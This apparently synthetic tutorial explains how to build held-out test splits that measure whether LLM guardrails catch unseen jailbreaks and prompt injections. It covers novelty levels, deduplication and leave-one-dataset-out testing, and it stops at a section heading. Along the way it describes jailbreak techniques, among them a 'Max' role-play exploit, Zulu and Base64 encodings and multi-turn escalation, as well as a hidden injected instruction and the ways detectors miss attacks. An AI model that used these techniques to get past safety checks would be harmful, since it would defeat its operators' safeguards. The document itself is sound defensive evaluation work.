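# How to build held-out attack splits that test guardrails against unseen jailbreaks

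## What a guardrail test measures and what counts as an unseen attack

A guardrail is a filter around a large language model that flags or blocks inputs or outputs its operator does not allow. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding wordings that get past this training. A guardrail adds a separate check that an operator can retrain as often as every week without changing the model. Guardrail makers usually report the share of attacks their product catches, which depends heavily on which attacks they tested and how closely those attacks resemble the ones in the training data.

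*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts guardrails by where they operate. Some score the user's prompt before the model receives it, some monitor the model's internal activity while it works, and some check the answer before it reaches the user. A guardrail can use a list of forbidden patterns, a trained classifier, or a second language model instructed to judge the text. Deployed systems combine these approaches. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of Anthropic's guardrail in which a small classifier scored each prompt and answer together and sent about a tenth of the traffic to a larger classifier for the decision.

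### Exploits, payloads and injections

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give a mild example of a prompt that a safety-trained model may well refuse: "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" They define a jailbreak as a modified version of such a prompt that tries to get an on-topic answer anyway. A simplified jailbreak might tell the model that it is Max, a stage character who answers every question, and then have someone ask Max about the stop sign.

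The question about the sign is the payload, and the part about Max is the exploit. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) represents the whole prompt as x = e‖p, an exploit e joined to a payload p. The two are easy to separate. Piet and colleagues collected 76 exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on them in 2023, and each had a placeholder where anyone could paste in a request.

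A guardrail can react to either the payload or the exploit, and it is not obvious in advance which. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that uses a model's internal activity, on attacks that add a machine-optimised string of characters to a request. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks, which all carried the same underlying request. The team then put 850 different requests into the same construction, and MTK caught 11.2%, so changing the payload made little difference. Removing the string, which was the exploit, raised detection to 93.5%.

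Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two terms. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about road signs, where somebody has hidden a line telling the assistant to finish with a pancake recipe. The user wants nothing forbidden. The attacker is a third party, and the attack works because the model receives the request and the page as one stream of text. Simon Willison coined the term for this mixing of trusted and untrusted content, and he still treats jailbreaking as a separate issue in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025).

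The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes a similar distinction in its glossary. In a jailbreak, the system's primary user tries to get around restrictions on the output, while a prompt injection exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. The categories overlap, since NIST also recognises injections that the user types in directly, and an injection can carry a jailbreak. Detecting injections is still a different task from detecting jailbreaks. The pancake line is harmless as text and suspicious only because of where it appears, so a result about injection detectors applies to jailbreak detectors only by analogy.

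### What the scores mean

Developers split their labelled prompts, both attacks and harmless ones, into three sets. They use the training set to fit the guardrail's internal parameters, and the validation set to choose between versions and set the threshold, the score above which the guardrail flags a prompt. The test set should play no part in training, model selection or threshold setting. Leakage occurs when information about the test set reaches any of these steps.

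Model selection is easy to overlook. Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK with about 50 random seeds per model, which varied the detector's reference prompts, the sample of attacks and some of the detector's internal randomness. The seed in the public release ranked first by average score on three of the four models and second on the other. They draw no conclusion about how the seeds were picked, but picking them by test score would produce this pattern.

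At a given threshold, two rates describe what a guardrail does. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. It is tempting to fold the two into one accuracy figure on a balanced set, half attacks and half harmless prompts. Real traffic is nowhere near balanced, though. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and compare two invented guardrails over a million prompts:

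| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 60% |
| FPR | 5% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | 95% | 80% |
| Attacks flagged, out of 1,000 | 950 | 600 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, out of 999,000 | 49,950 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 1.9% | 37.5% |

Guardrail A is 15 points more accurate than guardrail B, but hardly any operator could run it, because it would block some 50,000 innocent requests to stop 950 attacks. A fair comparison fixes the FPR first and then compares the TPRs. At an FPR of 0.1%, guardrail B catches 60% of attacks. Guardrail A might catch 70% or 5% at that setting, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

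Operators do work at such low rates. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Piet and colleagues also report TPR at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks.

Another common score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can mislead. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, which looks excellent, but the guardrail catches no attacks when the threshold is set for an FPR of 5%.

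Something very close to this happened with MTK and the optimised-string attacks on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.942 and, as above, a TPR of 11.4%, with an actual FPR of 5.4%. When they let the FPR rise to 7.6%, the TPR went to 100%. The attacks had bunched up just under the threshold. Averaged over twelve attack families on Llama-3, MTK's AUROC was 0.962, but its TPR was 74.2% with a 5% false-positive budget and only 17.4% with a 1% budget. (Where to put the threshold, and which harmless prompts to set it on, is a problem in its own right.)

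Attack success rate measures the whole system. It is the share of attacks that get past the guardrail and also draw a harmful answer from the model. Wang and colleagues and *SelfGrader* (2026) report it alongside the pass-guardrail rate, the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, which equals one minus the TPR for a guardrail on prompts. The two rates can differ widely. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a test on six attack families, the classifier Llama Guard let through 38.7% of attacks on average, but only 7.1% succeeded. The model itself resisted most of the attacks that Llama Guard missed, and even without a guardrail only 11.0% of attacks succeeded.

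Llama Guard stopped about 61% of all attacks but only about a third of those that would have succeeded. JBShield, another guardrail in the same test, flagged 23% of attacks and left the success rate at 11.0%, so nearly everything it caught would have failed anyway. Operators ultimately care about attack success, but it changes whenever the model behind the guardrail changes, so TPR is a better measure of how a guardrail handles unseen attacks.

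### Degrees of novelty

Willison is suspicious of vendors who advertise that their guardrails catch "95% of attacks", a rate that counts as failure in web security. The figure also doesn't specify which attacks were tested. A test prompt may be new only because its exact text was not in the training data, or it may differ from that data in more fundamental ways. The following list orders these kinds of novelty roughly from least to most demanding.

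1. A new payload in a known exploit. Max gets a different question, perhaps how to sneak into a cinema. A good score shows that the guardrail recognises Max, which is not much. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a defence that compares prompts with stored attacks by similarity, detected every attack from two old fixed templates. A test set can be scrupulously held out and still sit at this level: Wei and colleagues kept 317 requests unseen until after data collection, but the novelty lay in the requests and not in the exploits.

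2. New wording. Max becomes Vera, an actress who never turns a question down. Here a good score would show that the guardrail has picked up the idea of a character who must answer, and has not just memorised a passage of text.

3. A new transformation, meaning a rewriting that works on any prompt. The Max prompt arrives in Zulu, or in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. A good score suggests that the guardrail recovers the content under an unfamiliar surface. It might also mean that the guardrail flags every unfamiliar surface, and only harmless prompts in Zulu or Base64 can settle which.

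4. A new attack family, which gets past safety training in a different way. The user drops Max, chats about how road crews work, and edges towards the stop sign over many turns. Wei and colleagues' account of why jailbreaks work helps to explain why families can differ so much. Role-play sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe, while encodings succeed because safety training never covered such text. A detector of the first sort of trick has no particular reason to notice the second. A good score would show that the guardrail has learned something that attacks share, possibly the harmful request itself.

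A guardrail can catch far more attacks from a family it has seen than from one it hasn't. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of the optimised-string attacks. After Tehabsim and colleagues swapped examples built the same way into its reference prompts, it caught 100%, while its average on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

5. A new dataset. Another team gathers role-play attacks much like Max, with its own list of requests, its own formatting and its own rules for labelling. A good score shows that the guardrail does not lean on quirks of the collections it trained on, a reliance that random splits conceal and that inflates their scores. It shows nothing about new families if both datasets contain the same ones.

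6. A later date. Somebody first posts the exploit after the training data closed. A good score shows that the guardrail held up against whatever attackers really did move on to in that period, which may be a great deal or very little. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and saw its miss rate climb from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

7. A new author. A good score shows that the guardrail has not merely learned the habits of particular red-teamers, the people who attack a system in order to test it. Skill matters here as well as style. For one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, participants in a bounty programme found no single jailbreak that answered all the target questions in near-full detail. Experts outside the programme did find such jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

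8. An attacker who adapts to this guardrail. Someone sends the Max prompt, sees it blocked, changes it and tries again. A good score here is the strongest evidence on the list, but only as strong as the attacker's effort, so the results look different. Cunningham and colleagues report 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 red-teaming queries for a newer design, against 13 in 695,000 for an older one. The figures from Piet and colleagues and from Tehabsim and colleagues all assume an attacker who does not adapt.

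The order is rough, and the later items do not include the earlier ones. A new dataset can be full of old exploits, and a new author may copy Max word for word. NIST defines out-of-distribution data as data from a different time, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment, which covers several of these degrees at once. A claim that a guardrail "works out of distribution" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what was new.

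### Group-disjoint splits

To guarantee a particular kind of novelty, developers have to keep whole groups of prompts on one side of the split. Let D be the collection of labelled prompts, and let g be a function that assigns each prompt to a group, such as its exploit, its family or its dataset. For any part S of the collection, write g(S) for the set of groups that occur in it. A split into training and test sets is group-disjoint with respect to g if

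g(D_train) ∩ g(D_test) = ∅,

that is, if no group has members in both. The validation set needs the same separation from the test set, since choices made on it can leak too.

If g puts every distinct prompt in its own group, the condition rules out only exact duplicates. This is a weak guarantee, about the same as a random split gives after deduplication. Piet and colleagues drew 3,000 jailbreak prompts from their 76 JailbreakChat exploits and gave each prompt its own payload. They split the prompts by date. A random split would not have repeated any prompt, but it would have put many of the exploits on both sides, because each exploit had about 40 prompts on average.

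Some groupings are nested: if each exploit belongs to one family, a split that is disjoint by family is also disjoint by exploit. Families and datasets aren't nested, so testing on attacks that are new in both respects requires a split that is disjoint by both, which means discarding some data. For example, suppose datasets A and B each contain role-play and encoding attacks. If the training set is A's role-play attacks and the test set is B's encoding attacks, then A's encoding attacks and B's role-play attacks can't be used in either set.

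In a split by date, every date in the training set also has to come before every date in the test set, because training on March data and testing on February data would still satisfy the equation.

Choosing g means choosing which future attacks the score should forecast. Piet and colleagues simulate novices, who tend to take whichever exploit has the most votes, and experienced users, who follow what is currently trending. If a service mostly faces novices, next week's attacks will largely be old exploits with new requests in them. A split by payload may forecast those attacks rather well, while a split by family would probably underestimate the guardrail. If a company is worried about a technique that nobody has invented yet, the payload split would greatly overstate its guardrail's performance. No g suits the adaptive attacker, whose prompts are written only after the guardrail exists.

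## Recording where each attack came from and grouping its copies

A developer can keep related attacks on the same side of a split only if someone has recorded which ones are related. Recording this is easy when a prompt arrives and often impossible a year later. For example, someone looking at a block of Base64 can't tell who wrote the prompt inside it or whether it is one of many copies of an attack from 2023.

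### What to record

Recording nine fields for each attack is enough to build the splits in common use. The entries below describe a hypothetical copy of the Max prompt that someone translated into Zulu with a language model, encoded, and posted on a forum.

| Field | Example entry | Split it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Forum collection A | By dataset |
| Family | Role-play | By attack family |
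| Chain of transformations | Zulu, then Base64 | By transformation |
| Exploit identifier | Max | By exploit |
| Payload identifier | Stop sign | By payload |
| Author or team | Forum username | By red-teamer |
| Generating model | The model that translated it | By generator, so that one model's output stays together |
| First-seen date | 3 March 2023 | By date of discovery |
| Collection date | 10 June 2023 | By date, as a fallback: the exploit existed by then at the latest |

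The record lists transformations in the order they were applied, so that a developer can undo them in reverse and compare the underlying text. Harmless prompts need a record too, with the family and exploit left blank.

Each variant of a prompt should carry the original's identifiers, so that the whole group can be kept on one side of the split. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, pairs each base prompt with five paraphrases in different dialects and keeps all six in either training or test. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests whether AI tutors give in to students who insist on a mistake. Its benchmark has 360 misconceptions with nine variants each, and it keeps all nine on the same side. Neither paper concerns jailbreaks, but jailbreak variants can be tracked in the same way.

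Many collections contain whole prompts without separating the exploit from the payload. For a monitoring system, Piet and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, separate them. They gave it a few worked examples and asked it to return the payload, along with the prompt with a placeholder where the payload had been. The model was right 95% of the time, which is good enough for a first pass but would still leave about 150 errors in 3,000 prompts.

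Some fields will stay blank. A prompt whose attack family is unknown can't safely go on either side of a split by family, because it may belong to a held-out family if it is in the training set, or to a family seen in training if it is in the test set. It can still go in splits based on other fields.

### How quickly a random split leaks

Suppose that an exploit has n copies in the data, each with a different payload, and that every prompt has an 80% chance of going into training. Take one copy that landed in the test set. It has n − 1 siblings, and each of them stayed out of training with probability 0.2. The chance that none of them is in training is therefore

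0.2^(n−1).

If a random split puts 80% of prompts in training, a test prompt from an exploit with two copies has a 20% chance of having no sibling there. With three copies, the chance is 4%. Piet and colleagues' corpus of 3,000 prompts from 76 exploits has about 39 copies of each on average, which makes the chance 0.2^38, or roughly 3 in 10^27. Practically every test prompt from an average exploit would therefore have a sibling in training. Using the average makes the random split look slightly better than it is, because popular exploits supplied more of the prompts, so a test prompt picked at random tends to come from an exploit with more than 39 copies.

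The formula works for other proportions too. Kasneci and Kasneci put 30% of their misconceptions in a development set, which they use to refine their scoring rules. If they had instead drawn 30% of the individual dialogues at random, a test dialogue would have had about a 6% chance (0.7^8) of having no sibling in the development set.

A sibling in training can make a test attack easier for the guardrail to catch, though it doesn't always raise the score. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a set of 5,441 prompts to train and test a detector of prompt injections. Most of them combine one of 12 task templates with one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction. When Akhi set aside a random tenth of the training pool as a test, the detector scored 100.0%, but 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. On a separate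 test with new documents and new attack lines, accuracy was 75.5%. Copying doesn't explain the whole gap, because the harder test also contained three types of attack that were absent from training, and Akhi's further experiments point to those as the main cause. Even so, the score of 100.0% doesn't show how well the detector handles new attacks.

### Finding copies that nobody recorded

Where identifiers are missing, a developer has to infer the groups from the text. The usual first step is to normalise the text by converting it to lower case, collapsing runs of spaces and undoing any known encoding. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) study guardrails that read a model's internal activity. They had checked that no exact text appeared in two of their splits, but after normalising case and spacing they found eight pairs of matching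 prompts across splits. Eight pairs hardly matter among thousands of prompts, but a templated corpus could contain many more.

The choice of text to compare also matters. Shire and Kim removed fine-tuning conversations whose opening prompt matched an evaluation prompt, but other evaluation prompts turned up in later turns of the conversations they kept.

The next step is to look for long passages that test prompts share with the training set. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and two unrelated prompts seldom share a 13-gram, so a developer can flag every test prompt that shares at least one with the training set. This works well for a known exploit pasted into a longer text, but it misses prompts with fewer than 13 words. For example, "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" has 11 words. If it were in the training set, a test set made up entirely of exact copies of it would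 still have no flagged prompts.

Shorter runs can handle these cases. Let S(a) be the set of 3-grams in prompt a. The resemblance of two prompts is the number of 3-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

r(a, b) = |S(a) ∩ S(b)| / |S(a) ∪ S(b)|.

The stop-sign question has nine 3-grams. Changing "cut" to "take" alters three of them, so the two versions share six of twelve distinct 3-grams and have a resemblance of 0.5. Shire and Kim treat pairs with a resemblance of 0.5 or higher as near-duplicates, and they compute the exact resemblance for every pair of prompts. If "stop sign" also becomes "road sign", the resemblance drops to 4/14, or 0.29, and the rule no longer links the prompts.

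The result is different when exploits are long. If two prompts use the same 300-word exploit with unrelated 11-word payloads, their resemblance is about 0.93, and the rule correctly groups them as copies of one exploit. If two unrelated 300-word exploits carry the same 11-word payload, the resemblance is below 0.02, and the rule doesn't group them. A developer who wants to find shared payloads has to separate them from the exploits before comparing them, which is one more reason to record the exploit and payload separately.

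To find rewordings, developers use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

is 1 when they point the same way. For each test prompt, the developer finds the training prompt with the highest cosine, its nearest neighbour, and flags the test prompt if the cosine is above a chosen value.

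These checks flag pairs of attacks, which have to be combined into groups before they can be split. The standard solution is to link the two attacks in every flagged pair and treat everything connected by a chain of links as one cluster, called a connected component. If attack A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong in the same cluster, even when A and C have little in common. Shire and Kim placed each cluster whole in one split for the second phase of their study. Seven of their eight stray pairs came from the first phase, where they had only dropped identical texts. The eighth crossed into a training set they had carried over from an earlier version of the splits.

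Chains can grow too long when thousands of prompts recombine the same templates and documents, as in Akhi's corpus. Links could then join much of the data into one cluster that can't be divided between training and test. Akhi avoided this by splitting the ingredients before looking at whole prompts, so no document, attack line or harmless inserted instruction appears in both training and test.

### The ESLD audit

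Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, applied two of these checks to whole datasets. ESLD detects prompt injections, although several of the attack sets considered contain jailbreaks or plain harmful requests. Narendra screened more than 30 public datasets, comparing each attack set with all the other attack sets and each harmless set with all the other harmless sets. A dataset was admissible if at most 5% of its prompts shared a 13-gram with the others, after lowercasing, and at most 5% had a nearest neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more under the MPNet embedding model.

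Fourteen datasets passed, all well below the ceilings. The highest 13-gram rate was 0.07% and the highest paraphrase rate was 0.87%, both in harmless sets. Every admitted attack set scored zero on both measures.

The rejected sets included two of the best-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench had a paraphrase rate of about 15% but little 13-gram overlap, so a 13-gram check alone would have let it through. HarmBench's paraphrase rate was about 10%. These rates are probably partly due to some HarmBench requests being modelled on AdvBench. Three harmless sets failed on shared wording instead, because they contain templated text.

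Narendra lists WildJailbreak among the sets rejected for failing a threshold, which is puzzling because its reported paraphrase rate, about 3.5%, is under the ceiling.

The zeros depend on using 13-grams. With 7-grams, 4.7% of the prompts in AART and 2.1% of those in BeaverTails, both admitted attack sets, overlapped with the other attack sets. A 5% ceiling would also allow up to 50 close copies in a dataset of 1,000 prompts. Narendra's sets were much cleaner than that, but a developer who applies the same rule to messier data should also remove the individual copies.

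### What text comparison misses

Word matching misses many paraphrases, including in datasets outside AI security. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) examines a set of social-media posts to which its compilers had added altered versions of some posts. A check for similar wording flagged 29% of the test records. Tracing records to their original posts showed that 30.0% of the test records that passed the check still had a version of the same post in the training data. Altogether, 50.2% of the test set did, so the wording check had found a little under three-fifths of these records. The paper also describes an earlier classifier from the same field, whose developers had cut up and duplicated posts before dividing them into training and test sets. When Hammad and Rababah split the data by original post and duplicated only the training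 data, the classifier's score fell from about 0.96 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

Low similarity between training and test prompts is weak evidence of a clean split. *Not Safe for All* reports that no prompt in its test set had a 5-gram resemblance above 0.68 with a training prompt, and concludes that the test set does not paraphrase the training set. The figure can't support that conclusion, since a good paraphrase shares few 5-grams with its source. Keeping each base prompt in the same split as its paraphrases protects the test far better.

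Embeddings find many paraphrases, but their similarity scores reflect the whole text, not just the exploit. Two different exploits may score as similar because both ask about stop signs, while two prompts that use the same exploit with very different payloads may fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more copies but also more false matches. In Narendra's audit, lowering it from 0.85 to 0.70 raised the match rate for one harmless set, dolly15k, from 0.87% to 3.33%, and someone would have to read the extra matches to tell how many were real.

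Attacks from a shared generator are even harder to group. Suppose a team uses one language model to write a thousand jailbreaks, each with a new character and story. The jailbreaks may share no long phrase or topic, yet have the same rhythm and tend to end with a numbered list. A guardrail can learn these patterns and catch the model's other jailbreaks without learning much about jailbreaks in general. No pairwise comparison reliably reveals the shared source, so the only dependable protection is a record of the generating model and the instructions it received. Records also have gaps. For example, the mental-health paper traced altered copies but had no way to check for shared authors or discussion threads.

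### Splitting by payload

Once each row has a payload identifier, the simplest group-disjoint split keeps all copies of a harmful request in the same part. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used this kind of split to train safety judges, models that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Each question appeared many times in the corpus because sixteen chatbots had answered it and various attack techniques added more copies. After a random split, a judge could have recognised a question from training and guessed the verdict without weighing the answer. The researchers therefore assigned all rows with the same question to the same part, whichever chatbot or technique was involved, and then balanced harmful and safe answers across the parts. Because they matched questions by their text, a reworded question would still count as new.

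*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) set an influential precedent for this kind of split. It divides 510 harmful behaviours that an attacker might want from a model into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Developers of attacks and defences may not tune their methods on the test behaviours or on any that mean the same thing, even if they are worded differently.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods, and the same methods can turn both validation and test behaviours into prompts. That suited their aim of comparing attacks and defences on equal terms. But a guardrail trained on the validation behaviours under all 18 methods would be tested only on familiar exploits, so its score would cover only the lowest level of novelty, a new payload in a known exploit.

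Their own defence shows that such a score can hide weakness to other kinds of attack. They trained a chat model to resist machine-optimised strings, and those attacks then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B, a strong model at the time. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, including two in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Testing new behaviours with the same attack method could not have exposed this weakness. The same applies to guardrails, although the defence here was a trained model.

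### Holding out several things at once

Holding out attack families and payloads together leaves many prompts unused. If you write one prompt for every combination of 10 attack families and 50 payloads, you have 500 prompts. Holding out 2 families and 10 payloads leaves 320 prompts for training and 20 for testing. The other 160 fit neither set because only their family or only their payload is held out.

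| | 40 training payloads | 10 held-out payloads |
|---|---|---|
| **8 training families** | 320 prompts: training | 80 prompts: discarded |
| **2 held-out families** | 80 prompts: discarded | 20 prompts: test |

Each of the 160 discarded prompts pairs a held-out family with a training payload, or a training family with a held-out payload. Using them in training would reveal a held-out family or payload, and in the test they would not be fully new. Holding out only the 2 families would have given 400 training prompts and 100 test prompts, with none discarded. Holding out the payloads as well shrinks the training set by a fifth and the test set by four-fifths. With only 20 test prompts left, each miss lowers the TPR by five points.

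Holding out a fraction a of the families and a fraction b of the payloads leaves (1 − a)(1 − b) of the data for training and ab for testing. Each further criterion reduces both shares in the same way. If the prompts also came from several red-teamers and the developer held out a fifth of those red-teamers, about 256 prompts would remain for training and 4 for testing.

The developer can test on every prompt exactly once by rotating which families and payloads are held out. The developer divides the families into five pairs and the payloads into five groups of ten, then trains 25 guardrails, one for each combination of held-out pair and held-out group. Each guardrail still trains on only 320 prompts, and training a large guardrail 25 times may exceed the developer's budget.

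The discarded prompts can also serve as extra test sets. *The Model's Tell* (2026) does this for prompt-leakage attacks, which try to make a model reveal confidential text such as its operator's instructions. It paired confidential texts with attack templates, held out 30% of each, and tested detectors separately on new content, new attacks and both. The content is the text the attacker wants to extract, so it resembles a payload only loosely. The detectors use the probabilities the model assigns to certain words. One of them, End20, uses the last 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of the input. Another, Behavior, appends a sentence saying that the model will reveal the text and uses the probabilities of the words in that sentence. The AUROC figures for three cases were as follows:

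| Detector and model | Nothing new | New content | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End20, Llama-3.1-8B, operator's instructions | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| Behavior, Llama-3.1-8B, operator's instructions | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| End20, Qwen3-235B, retrieved documents | 0.972 | 0.928 | 0.896 | 0.805 |

On Llama, a split that held out only content would have made End20 look excellent, even though its performance on new attacks is close to guessing. Holding out the attacks revealed this weakness, and holding out the content as well changed almost nothing. On Qwen, holding out either attacks or content moderately reduced performance, and holding out both reduced it further, so a developer who held out only one would have overestimated the detector. Nobody can tell in advance which pattern a guardrail will follow, so it is useful to keep the mixed prompts and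 score them separately.

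## Holding out whole datasets

A guardrail can pass a test by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, even when no exploit or payload appears on both sides of the split. Suppose a developer combines two datasets. One holds jailbreaks like the Max prompt, copied from a forum that starts every post with a blank line. The other holds harmless questions that people typed into a search box. A guardrail that flags every prompt that starts with a blank line would score perfectly on a random split. But it would miss the Max prompt if somebody typed it without the blank line, and it would flag a harmless recipe from the same forum. The blank line is a source shortcut, a feature that predicts a prompt's label only because it reveals the prompt's dataset.

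Source shortcuts work best when a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless prompts, because identifying the dataset is then enough to predict the label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks, and merged two that use the same password-guarding instructions. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless prompts, and six contain both. Based on the published proportions, a classifier that could identify only a prompt's dataset, and always guessed that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

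### Can classifiers tell datasets apart?

Computer vision researchers ran into this problem long before language models had guardrails. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, as *Name that manufacturer* (2020) recounts. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the test on larger and more varied datasets, and modern networks still identified the source with surprisingly high accuracy.

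Prompts are at least as easy to match to their dataset. Fomin trained a classifier to name a prompt's dataset from a language model's internal activity. It was right 96.6% of the time with a processed form of the activity and 89.1% of the time with the raw activity, which the study's main guardrail uses. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

These results show that shortcuts are available, but a guardrail might still not use them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied what such guardrails learn by training probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same two datasets. One probe on Gemma-3-27B scored 99.4% on such prompts but caught none of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 1.2%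 of those in AdvBench.

The team then used GPT-4o to make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of it, so they had evidently learned to detect how the requests were phrased. The collapse is probably an extreme case, because most of the original prompts were plain harmful requests without an exploit, and training on a single pair of datasets makes shortcuts unusually easy to learn.

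A developer can easily check for this problem by training a classifier that uses only word counts. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that one scored between 84% and 100% on the same-dataset tests, and usually above 95%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives a similar result for prompt injection. It reports F1, which combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. A word-frequency classifier reached 0.966, while the best fine-tuned language model reached 0.988. The simple classifier scored 0.996 on prompts made from templates and 0.947 on prompts from real sources, so the templates had raised its overall score. A high word-count score shows that a guardrail could pass the test mostly by matching vocabulary. It doesn't prove that a given guardrail uses such shortcuts, since real attacks also have telltale vocabulary.

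### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

The usual remedy is leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO). Machine-learning researchers already used this kind of split for other problems, and Fomin applied it to attacks on language models. For K datasets D₁, …, D_K, the procedure is as follows:

1. Merge datasets that are versions of one another, and remove prompts that occur in more than one dataset.
2. Set aside one dataset, Dᵢ.
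3. Train a guardrail from scratch on the other K − 1 datasets. Choose its settings and threshold using those datasets only.
4. Run the guardrail on Dᵢ. Record the TPR if Dᵢ has attacks and the FPR if it has harmless prompts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every dataset has had its turn.
6. Report each dataset's result next to the average, and compare them with a random split of the same data.

The guardrail that the developer releases is separate from these K guardrails and would normally be trained on all K datasets. The LODO score estimates how well the same training method works on a dataset that was not used in training.

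Each prompt takes part in every training run except the one that holds out its own dataset. With N prompts in total, the K runs therefore process

(K − 1)N

training prompts between them. For Fomin's 17 datasets, that is about 1.7 million. Five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn, processes 4N, or about 420,000. Fomin's classifiers took minutes to train, but fine-tuning a large guardrail 17 times could cost too much. A developer could instead divide the datasets into five groups and hold out one group at a time. This costs about as much as five-fold cross-validation, though each guardrail then learns from fewer sources and may score lower.

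LODO also requires retraining the guardrail, which outsiders can't do for most released ones. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) instead compares one such detector's published training data directly with the benchmark cited in its favor.

### How far the scores fell

Fomin's attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections hidden in emails, code and other material. About half of them are hidden injections, so the overall figures describe jailbreak detection only in part. The main classifier is a linear probe, which adds up weighted measurements of a model's internal activity. Fomin trained one for each of four models and measured the AUROC under both kinds of split:

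| Model | Five-fold cross-validation | LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama, the probe scored a random harmless prompt above a random attack 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets did not show this increase. The probe's AUROC on them was 0.997, because their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

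Even the LODO scores may be slightly too high. For the models other than Llama, Fomin chose which part of the internal activity to read by comparing overall LODO accuracy, so the held-out datasets influenced model selection.

At a strict threshold (0.4% FPR), the probe caught only 45.8% of harmful requests and 20.4% of jailbreaks under LODO. Prompt Guard 2, a released classifier, caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks at the same FPR, although Fomin could not hold these datasets out of its training.

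Accuracy on individual datasets fell by anything from 1 to 25 points on Llama:

| Dataset | Official test set | LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different pools of prompts, so the gaps are approximate. For Mosscap, Fomin used 27,728 prompts from the official test set and 10,114 others for LODO. The official deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so chance alone could produce a gap of 2.5 points.

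A good result on one model may not carry over to another. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

### What causes the gap?

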